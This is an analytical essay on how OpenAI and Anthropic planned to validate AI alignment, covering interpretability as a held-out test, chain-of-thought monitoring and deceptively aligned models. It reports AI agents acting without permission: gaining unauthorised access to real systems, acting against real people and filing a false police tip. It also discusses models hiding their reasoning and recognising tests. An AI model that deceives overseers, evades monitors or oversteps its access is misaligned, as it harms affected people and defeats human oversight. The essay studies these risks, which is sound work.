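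The results were much worse for reward models, which matter most for alignment because they stand in for human judgment during training. With ordinary training, the strong model usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They also warned that their setup differs from the real problem, because human errors may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors, and because the strong model's original training data includes a lot of human work on the tasks they tested.

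The experiment is also limited as validation because Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to confirm that GPT-4 had generalized well. Developers who supervise a system beyond their own ability won't have those answers. A good average on tasks with known answers is a reason to expect good generalization elsewhere, but it couldn't reveal a model that behaved differently when it detected that its answers couldn't be checked. The plan still needed its other checks to find such a model.

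### The end of the team

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike announced in May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI, and within days the company dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get compute.

Fortune reported later that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never received anything close to 20%. The pledge was worded loosely enough that OpenAI could in principle have supplied most of the compute in later years or through other teams. But Leike's complaint is consistent with the report, and by then the team that was supposed to lead the work no longer existed.

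So the plan's failure to reach its third step is little evidence of whether the plan was sound. The critique and generalization experiments had given partial results, and OpenAI never ran the planned test of the full pipeline on deliberately misaligned models. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

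Interpretability research at OpenAI continued. In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues, including Sutskever and Leike, described a method that extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. A year later, OpenAI researchers studied models that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow kinds of bad advice or insecure code. They found a "toxic persona" feature that helped cause the change, and they could make a model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening it. This is close to the kind of finding Leike had hoped for in 2023, although the researchers already knew the models were misaligned when they looked.

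### OpenAI's plan in 2026

OpenAI still intends to build an automated researcher, but it now describes the goal more broadly. In 2023 Leike insisted his team wasn't trying to train a good machine learning researcher. He expected such models to arrive anyway, and saw the team's job as making their alignment research trustworthy. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) includes both "building an automated AI researcher" and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" in the company's first priority. He writes that the company directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

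OpenAI said on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its target of an automated "research intern", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The system completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, puts the agents' research output at more than three days' worth for each human day. eWeek cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace, since people still decide what needs doing. OpenAI is behind Leike's timetable, which had an automated alignment researcher mostly finished by the summer of 2026, though he had said that a delay would be "for the best reasons" if models weren't yet capable enough.

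Validation matters at least as much in Pachocki's plan as it did in Leike's. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalize, so he considers the ability to test alignment techniques arguably more important than the techniques themselves. The company's "primary bet" for testing them has been to read models' chains of thought. OpenAI rewards the results of a model's reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it also hid the chains of thought from users, mainly so that commercial or other pressures wouldn't later shape them.

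This extends to text the validation rule that Leike applied to internals. Like any held-out test, it depends on developers continuing to resist the temptation to train on it, which is no longer entirely within their control. As models reason in the middle of conversations with people and other AI systems, OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary it wanted to keep. Pachocki, who also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, now writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

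He hopes to supplement it by training monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. Such a monitor could catch something a model doesn't write down, but it wouldn't have to explain how the model works. People would judge it by whether its earlier alarms had been right, much as they would judge a behavioural test. Pachocki is less hopeful about full understanding. He compares research on models' internal mechanisms to neuroscience, which has explained many small parts of the brain but not how the brain works as a whole.

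OpenAI also brought in outside interpretability researchers. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named four organisations that would assess its models from within, including Goodfire, a startup that specialises in interpretability. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

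Goodfire's assignment differs from the independent check that Leike described. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the main objective of Goodfire's work is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This may well make the models safer, but an interpretability tool used this way is no longer a held-out test. The other assessors have tasks closer to validation. Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

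Leike said in 2023 that a real audit must be independent of the audited company, and that his own team therefore couldn't provide one. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the whole programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers.

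The 2023 plan implied a sequence in which heavier reliance on AI would require validation first. People could use AI critics straight away, while AI systems also helped to search models' internals. A model would have to be validated before developers handed it most alignment research, and interpretability was one way to do this, though not the only one. OpenAI has kept the first half of that sequence. Its agents already do some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it has checked how well its alignment training works mainly by reading chains of thought rather than by using interpretability.

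OpenAI has not clearly broken the second half of its Superalignment plan, because people still direct the agents' work and the plan would have allowed that much reliance without mature interpretability. The automated researcher planned for 2028 will be a harder test. Pachocki wants OpenAI to scale its systems only as far as it is confident they are safe, but he names no interpretability result that the company must have first. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a good theory of how models generalize soon without help from more powerful AI.

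## Anthropic's plan: interpretability as a test kept out of training

OpenAI treated interpretability as one of several checks on an automated researcher, and Leike thought another check could take its place. Anthropic planned to use interpretability to tell a model that is aligned from one that only appears to be, which it thought other methods could hardly do. It described this plan in its March 2023 strategy statement. Two years later, Amodei added rules for protecting the test.

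### A portfolio for three scenarios

Anthropic didn't know how hard alignment would be, so it planned for three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as human feedback and Constitutional AI are largely sufficient. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control the values of a system much more capable than people, so developers must not build one.

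Anthropic chose a portfolio of research instead of planning for one scenario. It expected to make the most difference in the intermediate cases. If alignment was "medium-easy", steady improvements to techniques like Constitutional AI might be enough. If it was "medium-hard", mechanistic interpretability seemed the most promising approach. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and to persuade the world's institutions to stop dangerous development.

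Some of the research in Anthropic's portfolio develops training methods, and some investigates whether those methods worked. Anthropic compared the first kind to a blue team that builds defences and the second to a red team that looks for holes in them. Interpretability belongs to the red team and scalable oversight mostly to the blue team. Anthropic thought scalable oversight might be the most promising way to train safe systems with more than human ability. It also expected better training methods to make AI systems honest enough to help with alignment research, so AI assistance was part of the plan from the start.

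Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet". It hoped to reverse-engineer networks well enough to audit them much as programmers review code, and so either find the unsafe parts or provide strong guarantees of safety. Interpretability matters more if oversight goes well, because if models passed every behavioural test, Anthropic would need it to tell whether it was in a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic.

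### Treating interpretability as a test set

Before training a model, machine learning researchers usually set aside some of their data as a test set. The model learns from the rest, and its score on the test set shows whether it has learned anything general. If the test examples get into the training data, the model can score well just by memorising them.

In a footnote to his April 2025 essay, Amodei applied the same idea to alignment. Human feedback, Constitutional AI and scalable oversight would serve as the training data, and interpretability would serve as the test set, kept separate for the same reason as Leike's validation tests.

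Amodei therefore argued that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on interpretability outputs, such as its features or circuits. He also argued that they should avoid using the test too many times in one production run to decide how to change the training. He expected repeated use to leak information about the test into training too, though much more slowly than direct training would.

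The difference in speed comes from how much each use of the test reveals. Developers learn very little from a pass or a fail about what the test checks for, whereas training on a feature adjusts the network at every step towards whatever makes that feature look right. A detailed report on which features seemed suspicious would fall somewhere in between.

Amodei meant the rules to apply to official, high-stakes production models. Researchers could still train experimental models against their tools, for example to see how quickly the tools stop working.

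The rules don't fit well with an analogy in the essay's main text. Amodei imagined developers using interpretability as a doctor uses an MRI scanner, by scanning the patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to check on progress. A doctor can repeat the scan as often as necessary because treating a tumour doesn't train it to look healthy on a scan. Repeated rounds of testing and retraining, however, might train a model to look safe to interpretability tools.

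### What a held-out test is worth

To see what the first rule protects, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are deceptively aligned. Before testing, a randomly chosen model then has a 10% chance of being deceptive.

| Test | Aligned models that pass | Deceptive models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | 882 of 900 (98%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 9.7% |
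| Internal test kept out of training | 810 of 900 (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 3.6% |
| Same internal test after training against it | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10% |

Almost every model passes the behavioural test, so a pass gives almost no information. The internal test wrongly fails more aligned models, but a pass is much more informative. Deceptive models pass it only a third as often as aligned ones, so a pass cuts the odds of deception from 1:9 to 1:27.

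Training against the internal test removes that difference. Both kinds of model now pass 90% of the time, so a model that passes still has the original 10% chance of being deceptive. Developers would see the overall pass rate rise from 84% to 90% and might mistake this for progress.

It could even be progress, because training against the test might make some models honest. Suppose half of the deceptive models became aligned and the other half learned to pass 90% of the time. A model that passed would then have a 5% chance of being deceptive. But 900 of the 1,000 models would still pass, the same number as if training had only taught deceptive models to hide, so the developers couldn't tell from the test which had happened.

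Keeping a test out of training preserves whatever value it has but doesn't make a weak test stronger. If passing the test is to lower the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to 1%, a test that passes 90% of aligned models can pass at most about 8% of deceptive ones.

### Why the number of attempts matters

The second rule guards against a problem that can arise even if no model learns to evade the test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a training method always produces deceptive models and the internal test wrongly clears 30% of them. Each time a model fails the test, the developers change something irrelevant and train another. Over five independent attempts, the chance that the test catches every model is only about 17% (0.7⁵), so the chance that at least one deceptive model passes is about 83%.

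Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training method is bad in this way. A pass on the first attempt lowers that to 3.6%, as before. If outsiders hear only that some model passed within five attempts, they should still put the chance at about 8.5%, barely below the original 10%. If they learn that four models failed before the fifth passed, they should be about 99% sure that the method is bad, since a sound one would rarely fail so often. Developers who report a pass should also report how many attempts it took.

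Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because successive versions of a model share most of their training. A test that catches one version may well catch the others, which makes a mistaken pass less likely than 83%. But developers would also make changes in response to the test results, and those changes might remove the warning sign without removing the problem.

### Amodei's forecasts and the change of direction in 2026

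The test-set plan requires interpretability methods that work. In April 2025, Amodei forecast that a reliable "MRI for AI" was five to ten years away, which would mean between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was optimistic especially because of recent work on tracing circuits and experiments that used interpretability to find flaws in models.

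On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the previous year. The team had mainly tried to understand networks fully. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and into describing models' thinking at other levels of detail.

Monitors that read activations are becoming more urgent, partly because chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

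According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. In a fourth, during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic partly blamed failures of operational security. But it also identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, so finding a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that developers can remove it.

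Investigations like these often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text work well enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on them in production. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

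It is too early to judge Amodei's longer forecast. The 2027 goal looks difficult, although a tool could detect most problems and still miss too many to serve as the main defence. The team has given up full understanding as its main aim, but this doesn't refute either forecast, because both were about diagnosing problems, which doesn't require a complete account of the network. The change does weaken Amodei's grounds for confidence, since he relied heavily on the circuits work that the team has made less central. It is at least consistent with Anthropic's 2023 statement that it would change direction if other research looked more promising.

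### Whether the test is still kept out of training

Lindsey wants to use interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour during training as well as after release, but using it during training may mean it is no longer a held-out test.

The new priorities are to monitor for misalignment that models don't put into words, find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and do basic research on how models think and generalize. None of this requires rewarding a model for having the right activations, so it is compatible with Amodei's first rule.

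Some interpretability methods change a model or involve training without breaking that rule. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses how Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting its activations to make it less likely to treat a situation as a test. Such an adjustment lasts only while researchers apply it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes how Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. These autoencoders require training, but the researchers train the software that translates the activations and leave the audited model unchanged.

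The second rule is harder to follow. If a monitor flags bad behaviour during training, developers will naturally look for the cause, change the data or the rewards, and check whether the monitor still flags it. Each time they do this, they use the test to shape the training. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire creates the same difficulty. Anthropic's published safety goals for 2026 don't limit how often developers may repeat these fixes and checks in one training run.

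Developers could use some interpretability tools for debugging and reserve others for a final check. Machine learning researchers similarly keep a validation set, which they consult often during development, separate from the test set. Reserving tools would help only if they could still detect problems that the debugging tools missed.

### The roadmap's alignment goal

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. Anthropic's archive of completed or changed goals, *Previous goals*, includes one that covered both interpretability and alignment assessment. Anthropic set this goal on February 19, 2026, with a target date of October 1. On July 10 it clarified when it had to update the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. It retired the whole goal on October 19.

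Under the goal, Anthropic committed to using both interpretability and other methods in its alignment assessments. It wanted interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", which is the right aim for a second check. Anthropic was highly confident that it could achieve the parts of the assessment goal that didn't involve interpretability, and moderately confident about the parts that did. It warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished by the initial release date. Natural language autoencoders show one reason, because they start as copies of the model they interpret and then need their own training.

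| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | It is an important part of the method, and all recent system cards include evidence from it |
| Test the alignment arguments, probably with deliberately misaligned models | Done, but less extensively than Anthropic had intended |
| Check a sample of training data and rewards against the constitution | Found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic no longer does it routinely |
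| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done, and Anthropic plans to continue |
| Audit internal models that could pose notable risks | No result reported |

The second row matters most for judging the assessments. Interpretability evidence in every system card shows that Anthropic uses the tools, but it doesn't show how often an assessment misses a flaw.

Anthropic's roadmap currently contains no dated goal for interpretability or alignment assessment. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective and will publish more about its thinking. For AI-assisted oversight, the roadmap's goal is that by January 1, 2027, Anthropic will have comprehensive records of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including concerning behaviour by its own AI systems.

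### Whether AI researchers ever had to wait

None of these plans makes mature interpretability a condition of using AI to do alignment research. In 2023 Anthropic said it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, but didn't say that interpretability would be one of them. It also had reasons not to wait, since many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and some safety methods, including debate, work only on large models.

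*The Checklist*, an essay about Anthropic's safety strategy, says developers should have largely solved "alignment fine-tuning", the stage of training that shapes a model's aims and behaviour, by the time AI systems can automate large parts of research. This requirement is about whether training works. Interpretability could help show that developers have met it, but the requirement doesn't specify how good interpretability must be.

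Amodei came closest to an interpretability-first position in 2025. He thought it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how very powerful and autonomous systems work. He also thought tests of models' internals would likely become a key part of how Anthropic decided whether to release its most capable models, but he didn't commit to this. He wrote that progress on interpretability was not all-or-nothing, since every advance makes it easier to diagnose problems.

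Anthropic's February 2026 alignment goal allowed AI models to start doing research internally before their audit was complete. Anthropic would assess a significantly more capable model before releasing it publicly, but a model doing "large-scale, fully autonomous research" internally only had to be assessed within a reasonable period. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves such decisions, could allow temporary use in the meantime and "usually will". This reverses the interpretability-first order where the case for that order is strongest, because an unaudited model could spend the interval doing research that later audits depend on.

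Anthropic has also loosened the policy that might once have forced it to wait. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that the third version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't provide enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

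In practice, Anthropic has developed interpretability and AI assistance at the same time. Claude was leading an estimated quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, four months before the interpretability team said its tools couldn't yet be a primary line of defence. This doesn't contradict anything Anthropic promised, and people still approve the work. But the company has named no interpretability result it must achieve before it gives Claude a larger share of the research.

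It may have to make that decision soon. The roadmap says Anthropic's AI systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to be running systematic alignment audits consistently by then, but has not made this a requirement. Some of the research Lindsey's team now favours should help immediately, but the part with a six-to-18-month horizon would pay off between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

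## The argument that interpretability must mature first

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made mature interpretability a condition of using AI for alignment research. The case that they should have has four premises:

1. An aligned model and a deceptively aligned one would both behave well under testing.
2. AI-assisted oversight trains models on their behaviour and judges them by it, so the better it works, the harder it becomes to tell the two apart.
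3. Only interpretability supplies evidence of another kind.
4. When developers rely on AI researchers, the resulting errors are hard to undo.

Therefore developers should not rely on AI researchers until interpretability is mature.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If behaviour can distinguish the two kinds of model, better testing might be enough. If errors are easy to undo, developers can rely on AI now and correct mistakes as they find them. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, accepts much of the first two premises but still wants AI systems to do most alignment research eventually. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) therefore helps show where the argument is strong and where it is overstated.

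### Whether both kinds of model pass

Premise 1 is true only of models that deceive well, because clumsy deceivers fail tests. Hubinger points out that the misaligned models developers had found by late 2025 were clumsy. They wrote their misaligned reasoning in their chains of thought, hid it badly, and revealed their misalignment in invented scenarios. He calls this the easy version of the problem.

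He expects a harder version, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an early example. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to zero, but it was also much better than its predecessors at noticing tests. When Lindsey's team adjusted its activations to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The original tests had stopped measuring what Anthropic wanted to know, and researchers had to intervene on the model's internals to find out how far off the results were. The increase doesn't show that the model had a hidden aim, since people also behave better when they think someone is watching.

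Hubinger's other reason is more speculative. A language model can play many characters, and he imagines training selecting among four: an aligned and a misaligned AI of modest ability, both drawn from fiction, and an aligned and a misaligned superintelligence as the model represents them. Training discards the superintelligences while the model is too weak to play them well, but starts to favour them as it becomes more capable. The misaligned superintelligence would hide its misalignment much better than the misaligned AI from fiction. If he is right, a long record of easily caught misbehaviour is weak evidence that the next model's misbehaviour will be easy to catch.

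The best argument against premise 1 uses models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. In a blind test that Anthropic described in March 2025, one team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated it using interpretability, behavioural techniques and analysis of its training data. Training data, which is easy to overlook in this debate, is evidence about where a model's aims came from, and researchers can use it without reading activations or trusting the model's behaviour.

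Researchers can also use planted flaws to test a training method instead of a finished model. They give some models a known hidden aim, apply the method, and check whether the aim survives. They can do this from behaviour alone because they know what triggers the aim. Hubinger suspects that the strongest future evidence for a training setup will come from careful trials on such models. The trials would have to be large. If a method removed the planted aim from all 40 models in a trial, researchers could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 7% of similar models. Lowering that figure to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 models without a failure.

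Studies of generalization offer another way around the premise, because they can change the estimated chance that a model is deceptive before anyone tests it. In the earlier example, 10% of models were deceptive, and passing a behavioural test barely lowered the chance that a model was one of them. If research showed that a training method produced deceptive models only 1% of the time, the estimate for a model trained that way would start at 1%, even if no behavioural test could tell deceptive models from the rest. Anthropic published two studies of this sort in May 2026. *Teaching Claude Why* examines how well safety training generalizes, with harmful behaviour by AI agents as its case study. *Model Spec Midtraining* reports that models generalize better from alignment training if they first learn to understand the document that describes how they should behave.

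In both approaches, researchers learn from cases they can check and apply the lesson to cases they can't. This is reasonable when the new model resembles those studied, but much less so if Hubinger is right that greater capability changes which characters training selects, because the trials would then have covered the wrong characters. So premise 1 is too strong for today's models but probably becomes more accurate as models improve.

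### What successful oversight leaves behind

Premise 2 is partly right, but it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 models are aligned, 60 are clumsy deceivers and 40 are skilled ones. Weak oversight catches half of the clumsy deceivers, so 970 models pass, of which 7.2% are deceptive. Better oversight catches all 60, so 940 pass, of which 4.3% are deceptive. Developers are clearly better off, but all the remaining deceptive models are skilled, and running more behavioural tests of the same kind won't find them.

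Training is more worrying than screening, because penalising clumsy deception can also produce skilled deceivers.

Hubinger's greatest concern is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such training rewards a model for gathering resources and influence, and enough of it might produce an agent with lasting goals. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training, so that its goals survived until release. Once it started doing so, it would get good results whatever its goals were, and training on results would no longer steer those goals, even if the ratings were more accurate. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20–25%, the highest of his estimates for the three sources he considered. Nearly two years later it still concerned him most, although developers had done too little of this training to have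 really encountered the problem.

However, in the version of recursive reward modelling that Kirk and colleagues described, the AI evaluator scores another system's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour. That would weaken premise 2, but only by making oversight depend on interpretability, which is what people who make this argument want.

Oversight may also work less well than premise 2 assumes. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* compares training a model whose actions people can't understand to improving its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His team spent much of 2025 trying to extend scalable oversight to hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If oversight stalls on these tasks, developers will have a worse training signal as well as an unsolved deception problem,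 and interpretability can fix only some of that.

### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe something close to premise 3. In his May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he explained why he had changed his mind. He was responding to Amodei, though he later added that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path.

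Nanda finds the reasoning behind the premise compelling. A sophisticated deceptive system could say whatever people wanted to hear, and faking its internal processes seems much harder. He objects that people hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. The tools that separate superposed concepts introduce errors, and researchers miss features or misread the ones they find, even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. If a search finds no sign of deception, the tools may have missed it.

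He also thought that researchers could get more out of behavioural methods. They could question many copies of a model separately and compare the answers, or train a model to be more forthcoming. They could also edit its written reasoning so that it continued as if it had concluded that nobody was testing it. A deceptive model might pass an ordinary test easily but struggle to stay consistent across all of these.

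Nanda didn't expect any of this to make superintelligence safe with high reliability, which he loosely defined as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Even three fully independent checks would each have to catch 90% of dangerous cases to reach that figure. He recommended treating interpretability as one check among several, valuable because its mistakes should differ from those of the others.

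Nanda's objection weakens premise 3 because other methods can supply some of the missing evidence, and because interpretability may never become as reliable as the argument requires. If it never does, waiting for it to mature would mean never relying on AI for alignment research. Nanda wasn't very confident in this forecast, particularly because he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He thought they were basically the only route to high reliability, either through research breakthroughs or as a core part of an oversight scheme. If so, waiting would postpone the work most likely to achieve that reliability.

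Hubinger's essay suggests a partial answer, because it considers how each method changes as models improve, whereas Nanda compares how reliable the methods are likely to be. Hubinger expects behavioural oversight to get harder as models become more capable, but sees no fundamental reason why overseeing their internals should. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it isn't clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test. That seems right, although many practical obstacles remain. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties of current systems that may not last.

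### The decline of readable reasoning

When he wrote, Nanda thought chain-of-thought monitoring was an easier win than interpretability for powerful systems short of superintelligence. He expected a model working at the limit of its ability to need written intermediate steps, so the text would probably contain the important information.

Two months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described how developers could accidentally lose this check. Further reinforcement learning might make the text less readable. Training final answers to look good might also alter the reasoning, because the same parts of the network can produce both. Even using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks could, over several training runs, favour models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag. Amodei's limit on repeated use of an internal test is meant to slow the same kind of selection.

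The early measurements were encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading reasoning models had little control over their written reasoning. The November study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found causes for concern besides basic training and reinforcement learning, including training on text written by models, which can also increase this control, and changes of architecture that help models reason without writing anything down. The two results are compatible, because control that was low in March could still be rising. But some of the causes Wang and colleagues identified are ordinary ways of improving a model, so developers can't easily avoid them all.

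Tests by Taylor and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute also support the argument that interpretability must mature first. According to the institute, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

If reading the chain of thought catches fewer misaligned models, interpretability becomes more valuable even if its tools stay the same. Suppose that reading the chain of thought misses 20 of 100 misaligned models, and an interpretability tool catches 60% of those, or 12. If reading later misses 50, the same tool catches 30, which supports Lindsey's view that interpretability work has become more urgent. But the two checks together now miss 20 models, up from eight. The decline of chain-of-thought reading is therefore a good reason to invest in interpretability, but it is not evidence that interpretability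 can replace it. AISI's May report, which drew on 25 expert interviews, concluded that emerging methods were not yet mature enough to compensate.

Developers may be able to recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its own output. The method uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It improved monitoring in all three of the test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is promising but limited evidence about frontier models, and the method would not help if developers adopted architectures that reason entirely in internal states. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such architectures would become dominant. If the architectures did, premise 3 would be much closer to the truth.

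The decline probably gives more support to premise 1. Hubinger could call the misaligned models of 2025 easy to detect partly because they wrote down their misaligned reasoning. As models write down less of their reasoning, more of the misaligned ones will look aligned.

### Which errors developers can undo

Developers can stop relying on an AI system at any time, but stopping doesn't always undo what the system has already done. In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk tests after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by the start of October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and was able to resume most evaluations. The institute changed its procedures within weeks, but this could not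 undo what the agents had done to those people.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists other cases from the same year, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. None of the agents was certifying that a successor was aligned, so these cases are weak evidence about alignment research. But they do show that work developers think of as internal can have effects outside the company.

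Most research errors look reversible by comparison. People can rerun an experiment, regrade answers or retrain a model from an earlier version if they notice the error, kept the records and still know how to do the work. But a false result that nobody doubts will stay in use however easy it would be to correct, and a misaligned model is unlikely to report that it wrongly approved its successor. Errors are hardest to undo where good behaviour hides them, so premise 4 depends partly on premise 1.

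It also matters whether trust grows or shrinks as one generation of AI systems helps check the next. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that if developers got the early stages right, they could be fairly confident that a system wasn't sabotaging them, and potentially even more confident in the next generation, though he immediately added "Or maybe not."

If the first approval has a 5% chance of being wrong and the risk stays the same, four approvals in a row are all correct 81% of the time. If each reliable generation halves the risk for the next, the figure rises to 91%. If each new generation is so much harder to judge that the risk doubles, it falls to 41%. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closest to reality.

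Developers can make some reliance easier to reverse by limiting what a misaligned model can access. Hubinger recommends AI control, which means making it as hard as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage research, so that developers can still get useful work out of it. He also wants tests based on records of real internal use, which models should find harder to tell from ordinary work. He expects both to give developers more time, but doesn't expect either to work at every level of capability.

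### Hubinger's alternative to waiting

Hubinger calls it "a very good plan" for developers to get as far as they can and then use AI systems to help solve the hard parts of alignment. But he gives four reasons why people should work on the hard parts now. Automation will be gradual, so alignment research may still need a lot of human work when the hard problems arrive. People who have never done the research won't know what to ask of an automated researcher or how to judge its results. A race between developers might leave too little time at the end. And the automated researcher must be aligned, which may require solving some of the hard problems first.

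The last reason comes close to the interpretability-first argument, but it depends on timing. If AI systems become good at alignment research before they can reliably deceive their developers, developers can use them heavily for a period without mature interpretability. If the ability to deceive comes first, that period may never come. Hubinger leaves the order open, and the evidence on either side is thin. Models in 2026 are already doing substantial research and are getting harder to monitor.

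He asks interpretability researchers to preserve the feedback that behavioural tests are ceasing to provide. He wants them to use their tools to watch for misalignment during training, and to build models with planted misalignment that only interpretability can detect, so that they can practise fixing it. Amodei's rules for a held-out test allow these practice models, but watching a production model during training would be hard to reconcile with those rules.

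He wants oversight researchers to develop methods that keep working when no person can supply the right answer. He would also have automated researchers work on all of these problems, including interpretability. His plan would improve interpretability and AI assistance at the same time, whereas the four premises imply that reliance on AI assistance should wait until interpretability matures.

### How far up the ladder the argument reaches

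The argument fails at lower levels of reliance, even if its first three premises are true, because people can still catch most bad suggestions and biased experiments. Waiting for interpretability to mature would mean losing a lot of useful work at these levels to prevent mistakes that are mostly recoverable.

When AI systems grade work, the argument has little force for code with reliable tests, but it begins to apply to fuzzy research questions, where people may be unable to tell a grader's subtle bias from good judgment. It is stronger when the AI's judgments become the training signal, and strongest when an AI system certifies a successor that could hide its aims.

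For those higher levels of reliance, the argument justifies waiting for evidence that doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but it doesn't show that all of this evidence must come from interpretability. Large trials on models with deliberately planted flaws could supply some of it, as could a better science of generalization. But that science is still immature, and reading a model's reasoning is a weaker check than it was when Nanda ranked it ahead of interpretability. A developer that wanted an AI system to certify its successor today would need more from interpretability than Nanda's 2025 portfolio required.

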